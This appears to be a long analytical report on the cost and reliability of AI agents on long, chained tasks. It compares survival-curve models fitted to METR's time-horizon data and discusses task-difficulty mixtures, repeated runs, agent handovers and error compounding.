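Some of a shop's work, such as building a new website before launch, forms a chain but can be repeated. An agent with a low success rate may still be useful for this work, because the owner can discard a failed attempt and pay for another. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator, multiplies the cost of one attempt by the average number of attempts needed to get the average cost of a success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability P, the average number needed is 1/P. Under a constant hazard, this equals 2^(t/T_50), where t is the length of the task and T_50 is the half-life.

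The calculator's defaults are 80 steps per hour of human work at $0.22 per step ($17.60 per hour), $150 per hour for a person, and a half-life of 5 hours. The table uses a half-life of 16 hours instead (own calculations).

| Length of task | One attempt | Average attempts needed | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $141 | 1.4 | $199 | $1,200 |
| 40 hours | $704 | 5.7 | $3,980 | $6,000 |
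| 160 hours | $2,816 | 1,024 | $2.9 million | $24,000 |

The agent is cheaper than the person on tasks of up to about 49 hours. Halving the price per step extends this limit by only 16 hours, because each half-life added to a task's length doubles the average number of attempts. A longer half-life helps much more. With a half-life of 52 hours, the agent would match the person's cost on the 160-hour task, taking eight or nine attempts on average (own calculations). An agent that must finish this task on its first attempt with 90% reliability needs a half-life 20 times as long.

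The formula overstates the cost in one respect, because it counts a full attempt even if the agent fails in the first hour. If the agent stops as soon as it fails and starts again, it works an average of (exp(λt) − 1)/λ hours to complete the task. For the 40-hour task, this is about 107 hours instead of 226, and the cost falls to about $1,890 (own calculation). The saving depends on noticing each failure immediately.

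Someone also has to check the results, but the calculator's default cost for human review is zero. If reviewing an attempt takes a fifth as long as the task takes a person, it adds $30 per hour of work, which is more than the agent costs. The limit then falls from 49 hours to about 26 (own calculation). As agents improve, this cost may not fall in proportion to their failures. METR expects that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take longer.

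The price per hour also varies with task length. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost in 2025 per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its 50% horizon of an hour and a half, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Because o3 failed half of those tasks, each successful hour cost about $700 (own calculation). Ord suspects that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. Even so, a calculator that assumes one price per hour for all task lengths probably underestimates the cost of tasks near an agent's limit.

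Recent models cost much less on short repairs, though retrying didn't always help. Playtech.ro's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a test in which the news site VentureBeat planted five kinds of fault in one of its own programs and gave four models three attempts at each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 10 of its 15 attempts for about $89, or $8.90 per success. Claude Opus 5.5 passed nine for $29, or $3.22 per success. All four models fixed the simplest fault every time, but all 12 attempts failed on the hardest, in which two errors hid each other. An average cost per success is a poor guide to the cost of such a task, because an agent that lacks the necessary skill can fail however many attempts the owner pays for.

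## Choosing a curve when the failure rate may change with task length

A half-life fully describes an agent only if its failure rate is constant. Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks fell more slowly with task length than they would under a constant hazard, and so did the success rates of the people METR timed. Both patterns suggest a hazard that falls as tasks get longer, which a curve needs a second parameter to describe. Analysts of METR's data mostly use either the Weibull curve or METR's own log-logistic curve. The two curves give similar success rates at the task lengths METR has tested, but different ones for a month of work.

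### The Weibull and log-logistic curves

Engineers often use the Weibull curve for machines whose risk of failure changes with age:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale, s, is the time at which survival has fallen to about 37%. The shape, k, determines how the hazard changes:

λ(t) = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1)

If k is 1, the hazard stays at 1/s and the curve is exponential. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, as it does for a pump that wears out, and falls if k is below 1, as the error rate does for a new employee learning the job.

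The effect of k is easier to see when the curve starts from the 50% horizon, T_50:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T_50)^k)

Under a constant hazard, the chance of success halves ten times over a task ten times as long as the horizon. With k = 0.6, it halves only about four times (10^0.6).

For METR's log-logistic curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), the hazard is

λ(t) = (β/h) × (t/h)^(β−1) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This hazard falls throughout if β is 1 or less, and rises before falling if β is above 1. On tasks much longer than the 50% horizon, h, the hazard is close to β/t, so doubling the task's length roughly halves it. The chance of success therefore declines very slowly on such tasks. With β = 0.8 and a 16-hour horizon, it falls from 14% at 160 hours to 8% at 320 hours, while under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and the same horizon it falls from 6% to 1.5% (own calculations).

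The log-logistic curve also has a rationale that doesn't involve survival. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post written in reply to Ord, treats a task like an opponent in a chess rating system. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player with score a beats one with score b with probability a/(a + b). If the agent's score is h^β and the task's score is t^β, the agent wins with probability h^β/(h^β + t^β), which is METR's curve. Under this model, the agent fails more often on longer tasks because they are stronger opponents, not because they expose it to risk for longer, and the "hazard" only describes the curve's slope.

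### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026, Fergus (Gus) Hamilton fitted both curves to METR's results separately for each AI model. He compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, and then checked the estimates with a statistical model of all the agents together.

Every AI model had a k below 1. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9 (Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*), while people had a value of about 0.37. Hamilton found no link between k and the size of the AI model. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but it fell no faster over the course of a task. The Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for the other seven. In the model that covered all the agents, the log-logistic fitted slightly better.

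These results changed Ord's mind because k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. He described the values as clustering around 0.6, with little change as models improved. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential one, which is the special case where k is 1.

Claude Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord because it had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low k flattens the curve and would produce that combination, so he had expected the model's k to be closer to the human value. Instead, its k resembled that of other agents, while its scale resembled that of humans. Ord suspected noise. In January 2026, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is more than four times the estimate,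 so the data can hardly determine the shape of the curve as well.

The human value is easier to check. In METR's results, the human success rate is 50% for tasks of an hour and a half. A Weibull curve through that point gives 22% at 12 hours with k = 0.37, close to the rate METR observed, and 9% with k = 0.6 (own calculations). Ord concludes that people and agents differ in an important way in how they cope with longer tasks.

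OpenAI's research tasks also provide some evidence of a falling hazard outside METR's suite. A Weibull curve through the success rates on its shorter and longer tasks has a k between 0.4 and 0.5 for both October and March (own calculations). Two points always lie on some Weibull curve, so this doesn't test whether a Weibull curve is the right shape. The longer tasks may also have involved different kinds of work.

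Hamilton took a k below 1 to mean that an agent's hazard falls as it gets further into a task. Zhao disputes this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard within each task is constant. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting success on a new task of a given length, drawn from a similar mixture.

### A 16-hour horizon under four curves

The next table shows how the choice of curve affects the results for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The log-logistic row uses β = 0.8, close to the value Zhao estimates for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's 228-task suite. The last row uses the human value of k. All figures in the table were calculated for this report.

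| Curve | 1 hour | 40 hours | 160 hours | 520 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 96% | 18% | 0.1% | effectively zero | 14 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 88% | 30% | 6% | 0.4% | 50 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 90% | 32% | 14% | 6% | 3 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 78% | 38% | 20% | 8% | 0.6 seconds |

At 160 hours, the highest estimate is about 200 times the lowest. An owner who relied on the exponential curve would rule out a month of chained work, but on the log-logistic curve, about one attempt in seven would succeed. That success rate is still far too low for a business that has to survive, though it might be enough for a website that the agent can attempt several times before launch.

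The exponential curve predicts the lowest success rates on long tasks and by far the highest on very short ones, so the order of the rows almost reverses in the last column. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the task length an agent can handle by a factor of 10 under a constant hazard, about 18 on this log-logistic curve, and about 46 on the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 (own calculations). The gap between the Weibull and log-logistic horizons depends on the values of k and β. At 99% it is less than a factor of four in the table, but Ord cites a factor of 20 from Hamilton's fits. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but concedes that the data don't favour it.

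A 99% horizon of 0.6 seconds may be less absurd than it looks, because METR mentions research that puts people's failure rate on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. If agents have a similar minimum failure rate, shortening a task stops helping at some point, and they have no 99.9% horizon because no task is short enough for them to succeed that often.

### Why a falling hazard helps long work and hurts short work

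All four curves pass through 50% at 16 hours, so they contain the same total risk up to that point and differ only in when it arrives. Under a constant hazard, the first hour accounts for one-sixteenth of that risk, or about 6%. With k = 0.6, it accounts for 19%, because the hazard starts high. The hazard then drops below the constant rate after about four and a half hours, and by hour 160 it is only a quarter of that rate (own calculations). A one-hour task therefore falls entirely within the high-risk period, while most of a 160-hour task runs at a lower hazard.

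This hurts the shop with 160 one-hour orders a month, which had a surplus of $2,390 under a constant hazard. With k = 0.6, about 20 orders fail instead of about 7, and the surplus falls to about $840. With the human k of 0.37, 35 orders fail and the shop loses about $1,020 (own calculations). These same values of k raise the chance of finishing a month-long chain from 0.1% to 6% and 20%, respectively.

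"Long" and "short" here are relative to the agent's horizon. An agent with a 90% chance of completing 160 hours of work must have a 50% horizon much longer than 160 hours, so the month is a short task for that agent. A falling hazard therefore makes the 90% target harder to reach. The required 50% horizon rises from 1,050 hours under a constant hazard to about 3,700 with k = 0.6, and to about 2,500 on the log-logistic curve with β = 0.8 (own calculations).

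The estimate also depends on which result the calculation starts from. Suppose a tester has measured only one-hour tasks and found a success rate of 95.8%. Under a constant hazard, that implies the 16-hour horizon. With k = 0.6, the same result implies a horizon of about 102 hours and a 40% chance of completing 160 hours (own calculations). An estimate that starts from short tasks and assumes a falling hazard can thus make a month of work look quite feasible even though the agent has been tested only on one-hour tasks. Starting from the longest tasks available reduces this danger because it requires less extrapolation.

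### How far the choice of curve moves METR's horizons

METR's published horizons also depend on the curve, though much less than the estimates for a month do. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry tested this by replacing its log-logistic curve with 11 alternatives. These included a Weibull curve, one curve with much thicker tails, one that caps success at 99.5%, and several methods that follow the data without assuming a formula, such as a rolling average.

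Reasonable alternative curves raised recent models' 80% horizons, in some cases doubling them, and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of curve because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, and it had few failures on long tasks to constrain the fit. Its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and most of the alternative estimates stayed within its published intervals.

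Barry's note also explains a mistake that METR had corrected earlier that month. The old fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Anyone who had extrapolated those models' old curves to a month would have overestimated their success, both because the horizons were too long and because a curve that is too shallow exaggerates success on tasks well beyond the horizon.

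Barry tested each curve's predictions by removing one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the remaining tasks and comparing its predictions with the results on the removed family. A log-logistic curve with the same slope β for every model predicted best. The Weibull curve and most versions of METR's own curve came next, with about equal accuracy. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the advantage of a shared slope, which outperformed METR's original method on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

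One model's slope shouldn't be given much weight, because it can change with the tasks used to measure it. Zhao's estimates of β for ten leading models on METR's current suite range from 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.01 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the lower slope gives a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour task and the higher one gives 9% (own calculations). GPT-5 had a β of 1.11 on METR's older suite and 0.79 on the current one. On the log-logistic curve, the older value implies a hazard that rises and then falls, while the current value implies one that only falls. GPT-5's slope changed because METR changed the tasks, and it could change again on a business's own tasks.

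An error in the horizon changes the predicted chance of success by a smaller factor if the hazard falls. Cutting the horizon from 16 hours to 10.4, the largest reduction in METR's range, lowers the chance of completing 160 hours from 0.1% to 0.002% under a constant hazard, from 6% to 3% with k = 0.6, and from 14% to 10% on the log-logistic curve (own calculations). For work lasting a month, the choice of curve therefore matters more than the exact horizon.

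### The middle of the curve and its two ends

Around the 50% horizon, METR's data show fairly clearly that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 84% of four-hour tasks under a constant hazard, but at 74% on a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and 75% on a log-logistic curve. At 40 hours, the figures are 18%, 30% and 32% (own calculations). Testers can detect differences of about ten percentage points across many models, but not the one or two points between the Weibull and log-logistic curves. For tasks of these lengths, it hardly matters which of those two curves a tester uses.

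Neither the Weibull nor the log-logistic curve is exactly right, even in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve levels off between 2 and 30 minutes and then steepens, which neither of those curves can do. It predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 of their measures, though much of the gain came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

For very short tasks, the obstacle is the quality and variety of the tests. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% broken or wrongly scored. If such faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

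METR's current suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them when it introduced the suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty will stay the same beyond the suite's 30-hour limit. It could flatten or steepen, and a check on the existing tasks would not reveal the change.

Telling the curves apart would take far fewer long tasks than short ones. A tester would need about 5,000 independent four-hour tasks to separate the Weibull and log-logistic predictions in the table by two standard errors, but only about 70 independent 160-hour tasks (own calculations). Those 70 tasks would take one person 11,200 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, not counting repeats to check the timings.

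## Telling a falling failure rate from a mixture of easy and hard tasks

Even 70 results on month-long tasks would show only how success falls with length, not why it falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. The agent may become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Or some tasks may be easier than others of the same length, with the hourly risk of failure staying constant within each task. Statisticians call such hidden differences frailty, which for agents means task heterogeneity. Both explanations can produce the same curve, but they imply very different chances that a shop lasts a month.

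### Hard tasks fail first

Suppose an agent starts 100 long tasks. Half are hard, with a hazard of 0.2 per hour, and half are easy, with a hazard of 0.005 per hour. After five hours, about 18 hard tasks and 49 easy ones have not failed. After 20 hours, about one hard task and 45 easy ones remain. Each task's hazard has stayed the same, but the average hazard of the surviving tasks has fallen from 0.10 per hour at the start to 0.058 after five hours and 0.009 after 20 (own calculations).

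The average survival curve for the two types is

S(t) = ½ exp(−0.2t) + ½ exp(−0.005t)

The mixture's success rate falls to 50% at about 13.6 hours and is still about 22% after 160 hours. A constant hazard with the same half-life would give 0.03% at 160 hours. A Weibull curve drawn through the mixture's success rates at one hour and at 13.6 hours has a shape k of 0.75, well inside the range that Hamilton found for leading models, even though every task in the mixture has a constant hazard, with k exactly 1 (own calculations).

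Zhao traces this effect to a demography paper, *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979). The frailest members of a population tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors rises more slowly than each person's own risk does.

Ord made the same point about agents in his footnote on easy and hard tasks. METR fits a separate curve to each agent, so it doesn't mix strong and weak agents, but each curve still mixes easy and hard tasks. Every task could therefore have a constant hazard even if the average hazard falls over time.

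### One long task or many new ones

Because a business gets new tasks every day, it matters whether the flat curve comes from a falling failure rate or from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The table gives the chance that 160 hours of work from the two-type mixture all succeeds, for different ways of dividing the work (own calculations).

| Month's work | Success rate per task | Chance that everything succeeds |
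|---|---|---|
| One 160-hour task | 22% | 22% |
| 4 different 40-hour tasks | 41% | 2.8% |
| 20 different 8-hour tasks | 58% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 160 different one-hour tasks | 91% | 1 in 6 million |
| The same one-hour task, 160 times | 91% | 22% |

An agent given one long task has a 50% chance of getting an easy one, which it completes 45% of the time. An agent given 160 different tasks will get about 80 hard ones and has to succeed at all of them. The share of hard tasks doesn't fall over the month, because more arrive each morning.

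For the 160 different tasks, even the constant-hazard model is far too optimistic if the tester uses the 13.6-hour half-life from the average curve, which predicts a 1 in 3,500 chance of completing them all. A 91% success rate on one-hour tasks implies a half-life of only 7.1 hours, which gives the correct answer (own calculations). An owner whose work comes in separate pieces should therefore measure the success rate on pieces of that size and multiply the rates together, rather than read the 160-hour point off a curve.

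In the last row, the difficulty stays the same all month. Repeating one task 160 times is then as risky as doing one 160-hour task, because the agent draws an easy or a hard task only once. A real shop has both fixed and changing sources of difficulty. Its accounting software and its main supplier's website are the same every day, while customers bring new problems. If difficulty came entirely from the fixed features, an agent that had not failed after 20 hours would have a 98% chance of being in an easy shop (own calculation). Surviving 20 hours of new customer problems would be much weaker evidence about the problems to come.

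With a mixture, the owner can also reduce the risk by declining hard orders, an option that a falling hazard would not offer. Of the 160 different orders, about 15 would fail on average, and nearly all of those would be hard ones. Without the hard orders, the agent would have a 67% chance of completing the remaining 80 without a failure (own calculations). Someone has to recognise the hard orders in advance, though, and agents may not be much help. Researchers at Princeton found that recent models had become better at stating how likely they were to be right on average, but no better at telling which tasks they would solve.

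### How much tasks of the same length differ

Repeated runs show that METR's tasks differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. This would have happened about 60% of the time if length alone determined an agent's chance of success, but it happened 83% of the time.

To account for this, Nguyen and Fithian gave each task a hidden difficulty that depends partly on its length, partly on its family of similar tasks and partly on the task itself. Because a task can suit one agent better than another of equal overall ability, they also allowed runs by the same agent on the same task to resemble each other.

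The spread in difficulty is harder to measure. In Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a sizable share of tasks were as hard as typical tasks 22 times as long. Moss therefore distinguishes the 80% horizon for a task of average difficulty for its length from the 80% horizon for a task picked at random, which may be much harder. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated the first at about 21 minutes and the second at 0.8 minutes. METR's own figure was 15 minutes.

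A shop owner needs the horizon for random tasks, because customers' problems vary in difficulty. But Moss's estimates of it are probably too low. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, since METR fits it to all the tasks of each length, and Moss accepted that the original post had misdescribed METR's method. Separately, a statistician who works with METR pointed out that Moss's model treats guesses of how long tasks take people as if they were measurements, so an error in a guess looks like a difference in difficulty. The statistician's own model, which used only timed tasks to calculate horizons, put the 80% horizons of recent agents at about twice METR's figures.

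Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, but nobody has established by how much. The spread is probably wider in a business than in METR's task suite. Running a shop also requires visual computer use, for which METR found much shorter time horizons.

High agreement between runs also doesn't mean that agents are consistent in other kinds of work. *New Paper*, a post in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, describes a test in which agents attempted each task five times, with the instructions reworded each time. The tasks came from one benchmark for general assistants and another that simulates customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried again, and over 18 months agents' accuracy improved substantially but their reliability improved only modestly. Much of a shop's work resembles the customer service tasks, so its owner should expect random failures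 as well as tasks that the agent can never do.

### Why the average curve can't settle the question

Zhao works out exactly what a success curve can reveal about the hazard within a task. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Here Z is the task's frailty, which is higher for harder tasks. The shape k is the same for all tasks and describes how the hazard changes during each task. A tester who runs many different tasks once each sees only the average of p over all values of Z.

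Averaging over Z can flatten the curve but never steepen it. If a Weibull curve fitted to the results has a shape of 0.6, the shape within each task is at least 0.6 and could be 1 or 2 if difficulty varies in the right way. The same is true of METR's log-logistic curve. A curve with β = 0.8 is compatible with any k of 0.8 or more, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Larger samples don't help to distinguish these possibilities, because they all produce exactly the same curve. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but varied widely in difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

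An owner can use METR's published horizons alone to check whether a mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain the falling failure rate in METR's curve. The 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon, so β is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter as long. In that case, each task could have a constant hazard, with the rate falling only because hazards differ between tasks. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a ratio of about a tenth, well below a quarter.

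Hamilton's fits therefore don't show that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, though they can still predict success on new tasks from the same mixture.

Mahendrakar reaches a similar view in *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026), which Zhao cites. Mahendrakar argues that constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe the same data at different levels. According to the paper's full title, the 50% trend "barely depends on which is right", but every forecast of high reliability does depend on it. Mahendrakar recommends that testers run each task several times and publish each task's success rate.

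### What a second run adds

Running every task twice provides the missing information, if the two runs are independent. Given a task's frailty, the chance that both succeed is p², which equals exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k). The factor of 2 has the same effect as making the task longer, because 2(t/s)^k equals (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k. Averaging over all tasks then gives

chance that two runs succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

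Under a constant hazard, two successful ten-hour runs are as likely as one successful 20-hour run, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. In the two-type example, both runs therefore succeed half the time at a task length of 6.8 hours, half the 13.6 hours for a single run. This ratio of 2 shows that k is 1, even though the average curve suggested 0.75.

The next table applies the formula to an agent with a 16-hour horizon and β = 0.8. All four rows have the same success curve for single runs (own calculations).

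| Hazard within each task | Length at which both runs succeed half the time | Chance that both runs of a 16-hour task succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.8 | 6.7 hours | 33% |
| Constant, k = 1 | 8 hours | 36% |
| Rising, k = 2 | 11.3 hours | 43% |
| Each task always succeeds or always fails | 16 hours | 50% |

Agreement between runs points to a rising hazard. If runs agree strongly, the tasks must differ a great deal in difficulty, and these differences flatten the average curve. For the average curve to be as steep as it is, the curve for each task must be even steeper.

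To estimate pass^r, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of r runs of a task, a tester can run the task at least r times and calculate the share of all possible groups of r runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 5 runs, 3 of the 10 possible pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass² is 30%. Squaring the 60% success rate would give 36%, which is too high on average because chance variation in a small number of runs inflates the square.

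The differences in the last column are small compared with the noise in a realistic test. Even if the single-run success rate is known, telling a k of 0.8 from a k of 2 by two standard errors would take about 100 different 16-hour tasks, and telling 0.8 from 1 would take about 900 (own calculations). METR has five tasks that long. Zhao therefore had to combine tasks of all lengths, which requires more assumptions.

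### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. For each AI model with enough repeated runs, Zhao estimated 1/k with a 95% interval. The hazard falls within a task if 1/k is above 1 and rises if it is below 1.

No interval in the main analyses lay entirely above 1, so METR's repeated runs provide no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as proof that there isn't one.

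Zhao counts models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes as leading. For these models, most intervals suggested a rising hazard. The table shows how many had an interval entirely below 1.

| Runs and tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
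| Only tasks with guessed human times | none available | 0 of 6 |

The second row compares pairs of runs from different batches to avoid a false sign of a rising hazard. If METR started several runs at the same time and a server failed, all of them might fail together, and their agreement would have nothing to do with the task. In the older release, the results for all five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, still pointed to a rising hazard.

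The results from the newer release are much less clear. With all tasks included, the typical k across its eligible models was about 1.5. It was about 1.3 on tasks that METR had timed people doing and about 1.0 on tasks with guessed times, although fewer models had enough data for the last estimate (own conversions from Zhao's medians of 1/k). Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, which may explain some of the zeros in the table, but the estimates also changed. Zhao suggests that the two sets may contain different kinds of tasks or that errors in the human times may be responsible, but can't tell which.

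The older release may have the same weakness. For that release, Zhao didn't repeat the comparison between batches separately for timed and guessed tasks. When the analysis used all pairs of runs but only timed tasks, two of the five models no longer had an interval below 1. The two releases also share 155 tasks, so the newer one is not an independent check on the older one.

Another analysis of the same runs points in the same direction. In *The reliability gap* (2026), as Zhao reports, Merlet Echavarría measured the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs. The ordinary horizon was on average 2.33 times as long as this in the older release and 2.39 times as long in the newer one. In Zhao's model the ratio is 4^(1/k), which would be 4 under a constant hazard and about 10 if k were 0.6 (own calculation). The observed ratios correspond to a k of about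 1.6. Merlet Echavarría treats the ratio as a gap in reliability and draws no conclusion about the hazard within a task.

### What the rising hazard depends on

The most important assumption is that the first four hours of an eight-hour task, for example, are about as risky as a complete four-hour task. METR's data can't confirm this, because each task in the suite comes in only one length.

Without that assumption, a k above 1 could instead mean that an eight-hour task is more than twice as difficult for an agent as a four-hour one, while the risk stays the same from hour to hour within each task. Zhao regards both readings as consistent with the data.

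Some of the estimates are easier to believe on the second reading. For GPT-5 in the older release, the pairs from different batches give a k of about 3.3, with an interval from 1.9 to 8. If this k describes the hazard within a run, the risk of failure per hour rises about fivefold each time the agent doubles the work it has done (own calculation). Few agents could complete long tasks if their work deteriorated that quickly.

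A missing skill could also produce a high k without any deterioration. Suppose a task requires the agent to read a chart in its third hour, and the agent can't read charts. Every run goes well for two hours and fails in the third, so the hazard jumps from zero to a very high value. In Zhao's model, k becomes infinite if the agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task. In 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed, so skills that agents have or lack may explain much of why k is high.

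The method also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Nguyen and Fithian let the spread vary with length in their model, and there is no obvious reason why two-minute questions should vary in difficulty as much as two-day projects. Zhao also assumes that average success follows METR's log-logistic curve and that METR did not use the tasks' results to choose which ones to repeat. Comparing batches won't reveal a lasting fault in the test software that makes the agent fail runs in different batches.

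Zhao tested the model by estimating k again from sets of three runs. The two estimates should agree, but they differed significantly for 5 of 20 AI models in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older one. Only one of the AI models that failed this check was a leading one. Random errors in the human times would make 1/k look too large, which would hide a rising hazard rather than create the appearance of one.

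Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. It discloses that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. The formula for two runs and the argument that averaging flattens a curve are both short enough for a reader to verify. The intervals depend on many choices in the code, which is public, and they deserve less confidence until someone else reproduces them.

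The evidence against inferring a falling failure rate from the curve is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the rate rises. An owner should not count on an agent becoming less likely to fail as the month goes on.

### Replacing an agent in the middle of a task

A falling hazard would be a reason not to replace an agent during a long project, because a fresh agent would start at the higher early hazard. By this argument, dividing a month of work among several agents is worse than leaving it all to one.

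The table shows when the argument works. It gives the chance of completing a 160-hour project if each agent has a half-life of 16 hours on it and every handover is perfect, with no lost information or hidden errors (own calculations).

| Hazard within a run | One agent throughout | Fresh agent every 8 hours | Fresh agent every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.6 | 6% | 0.01% | 0.0006% |
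| Constant, k = 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Rising, k = 2 | effectively zero | 3% | 18% |

If the hazard falls within a run, replacing the agent every four hours makes success about 10,000 times less likely. If the hazard rises, the same policy increases the chance of success from almost zero to nearly one in five. If the hazard is constant, replacement makes no difference, because the risk of failure doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running.

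The argument fails if the average curve is flat because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose ten agents work in turn on a 160-hour project drawn from the two-type mixture, 16 hours each. Agents complete 48% of separate 16-hour tasks from that mixture, and raising 48% to the tenth power gives a success rate of 0.07%. But this calculation treats each handover as if it brought a new project. All ten agents are working on the same project, which is either easy or hard for every one of them, so their real chance of success is 22%, the same as for one agent working alone (own calculations).

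Even when the hazard is rising, replacing the agent helps only if the growing risk comes from the agent itself, for example because its record of earlier work has become long and confusing. If the later stages of a project are harder, or require a skill the agent lacks, a fresh copy of the same model will have the same trouble. Handovers also lose information, and a new agent may accept a wrong stock count from its predecessor.

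METR's data contain no handovers, so they can't show which of these cases applies. A tester could find out by starting many runs of the same long tasks and, in a random half of them, passing the work to a fresh copy of the agent partway through. If the fresh copies did worse than the agents that kept going, that would be a reason to keep one agent in charge for the whole month, but the flatness of the average curve is not a reason to do so.

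## Allowing for errors that compound and errors that are corrected

Whether a fresh copy of an agent would do better depends on how an early error affects the rest of the run. An agent that enters a wrong stock count on Monday may order too much on Tuesday, compounding the error, or it may notice the mismatch and correct the count. METR's scores can't distinguish these cases, because they record only how each run ended. Several research groups have therefore studied runs one step at a time.

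### The argument that errors must accumulate

The simplest step-by-step model allows for neither compounding nor correction. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he put it forward. Language models write autoregressively, which means that they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and base each on the tokens before it. Let e be the chance that a token takes the answer off every path to a correct one. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

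(1 − e)ⁿ

This is the constant-hazard model with tokens in place of hours. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates a half-life of about 70 tokens at a per-token error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%. LeCun concludes that autoregressive models are "doomed", and was still defending this view in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

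The argument assumes that errors are independent, so the chance of an error stays the same whatever the model has written so far. It also assumes that the model never corrects itself, so a single wrong token ruins the answer. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions whether these assumptions describe the systems people run, especially when a program checks the output. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

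The second premise is hard to reconcile with long tasks. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens on a task and succeeds half the time, the formula implies an error rate of about 1 in 144,000 tokens (own calculation). The agent more likely writes many wrong tokens and recovers from them. A comment in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes this point about models that reason in writing. They can revise a wrong answer into a right one, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

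Small random errors seem to accumulate on long mechanical tasks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers put the complete method in the prompt and labelled the disks in random order so that the models could not rely on a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, in line with the paper's model of accumulating random errors.

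### When one error leads to another

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if errors are independent, the number of steps an agent can complete grows faster and faster as its success rate per step approaches 100%, so small gains in accuracy matter a great deal. They then tested whether that rate stays constant during a run, and found that it doesn't.

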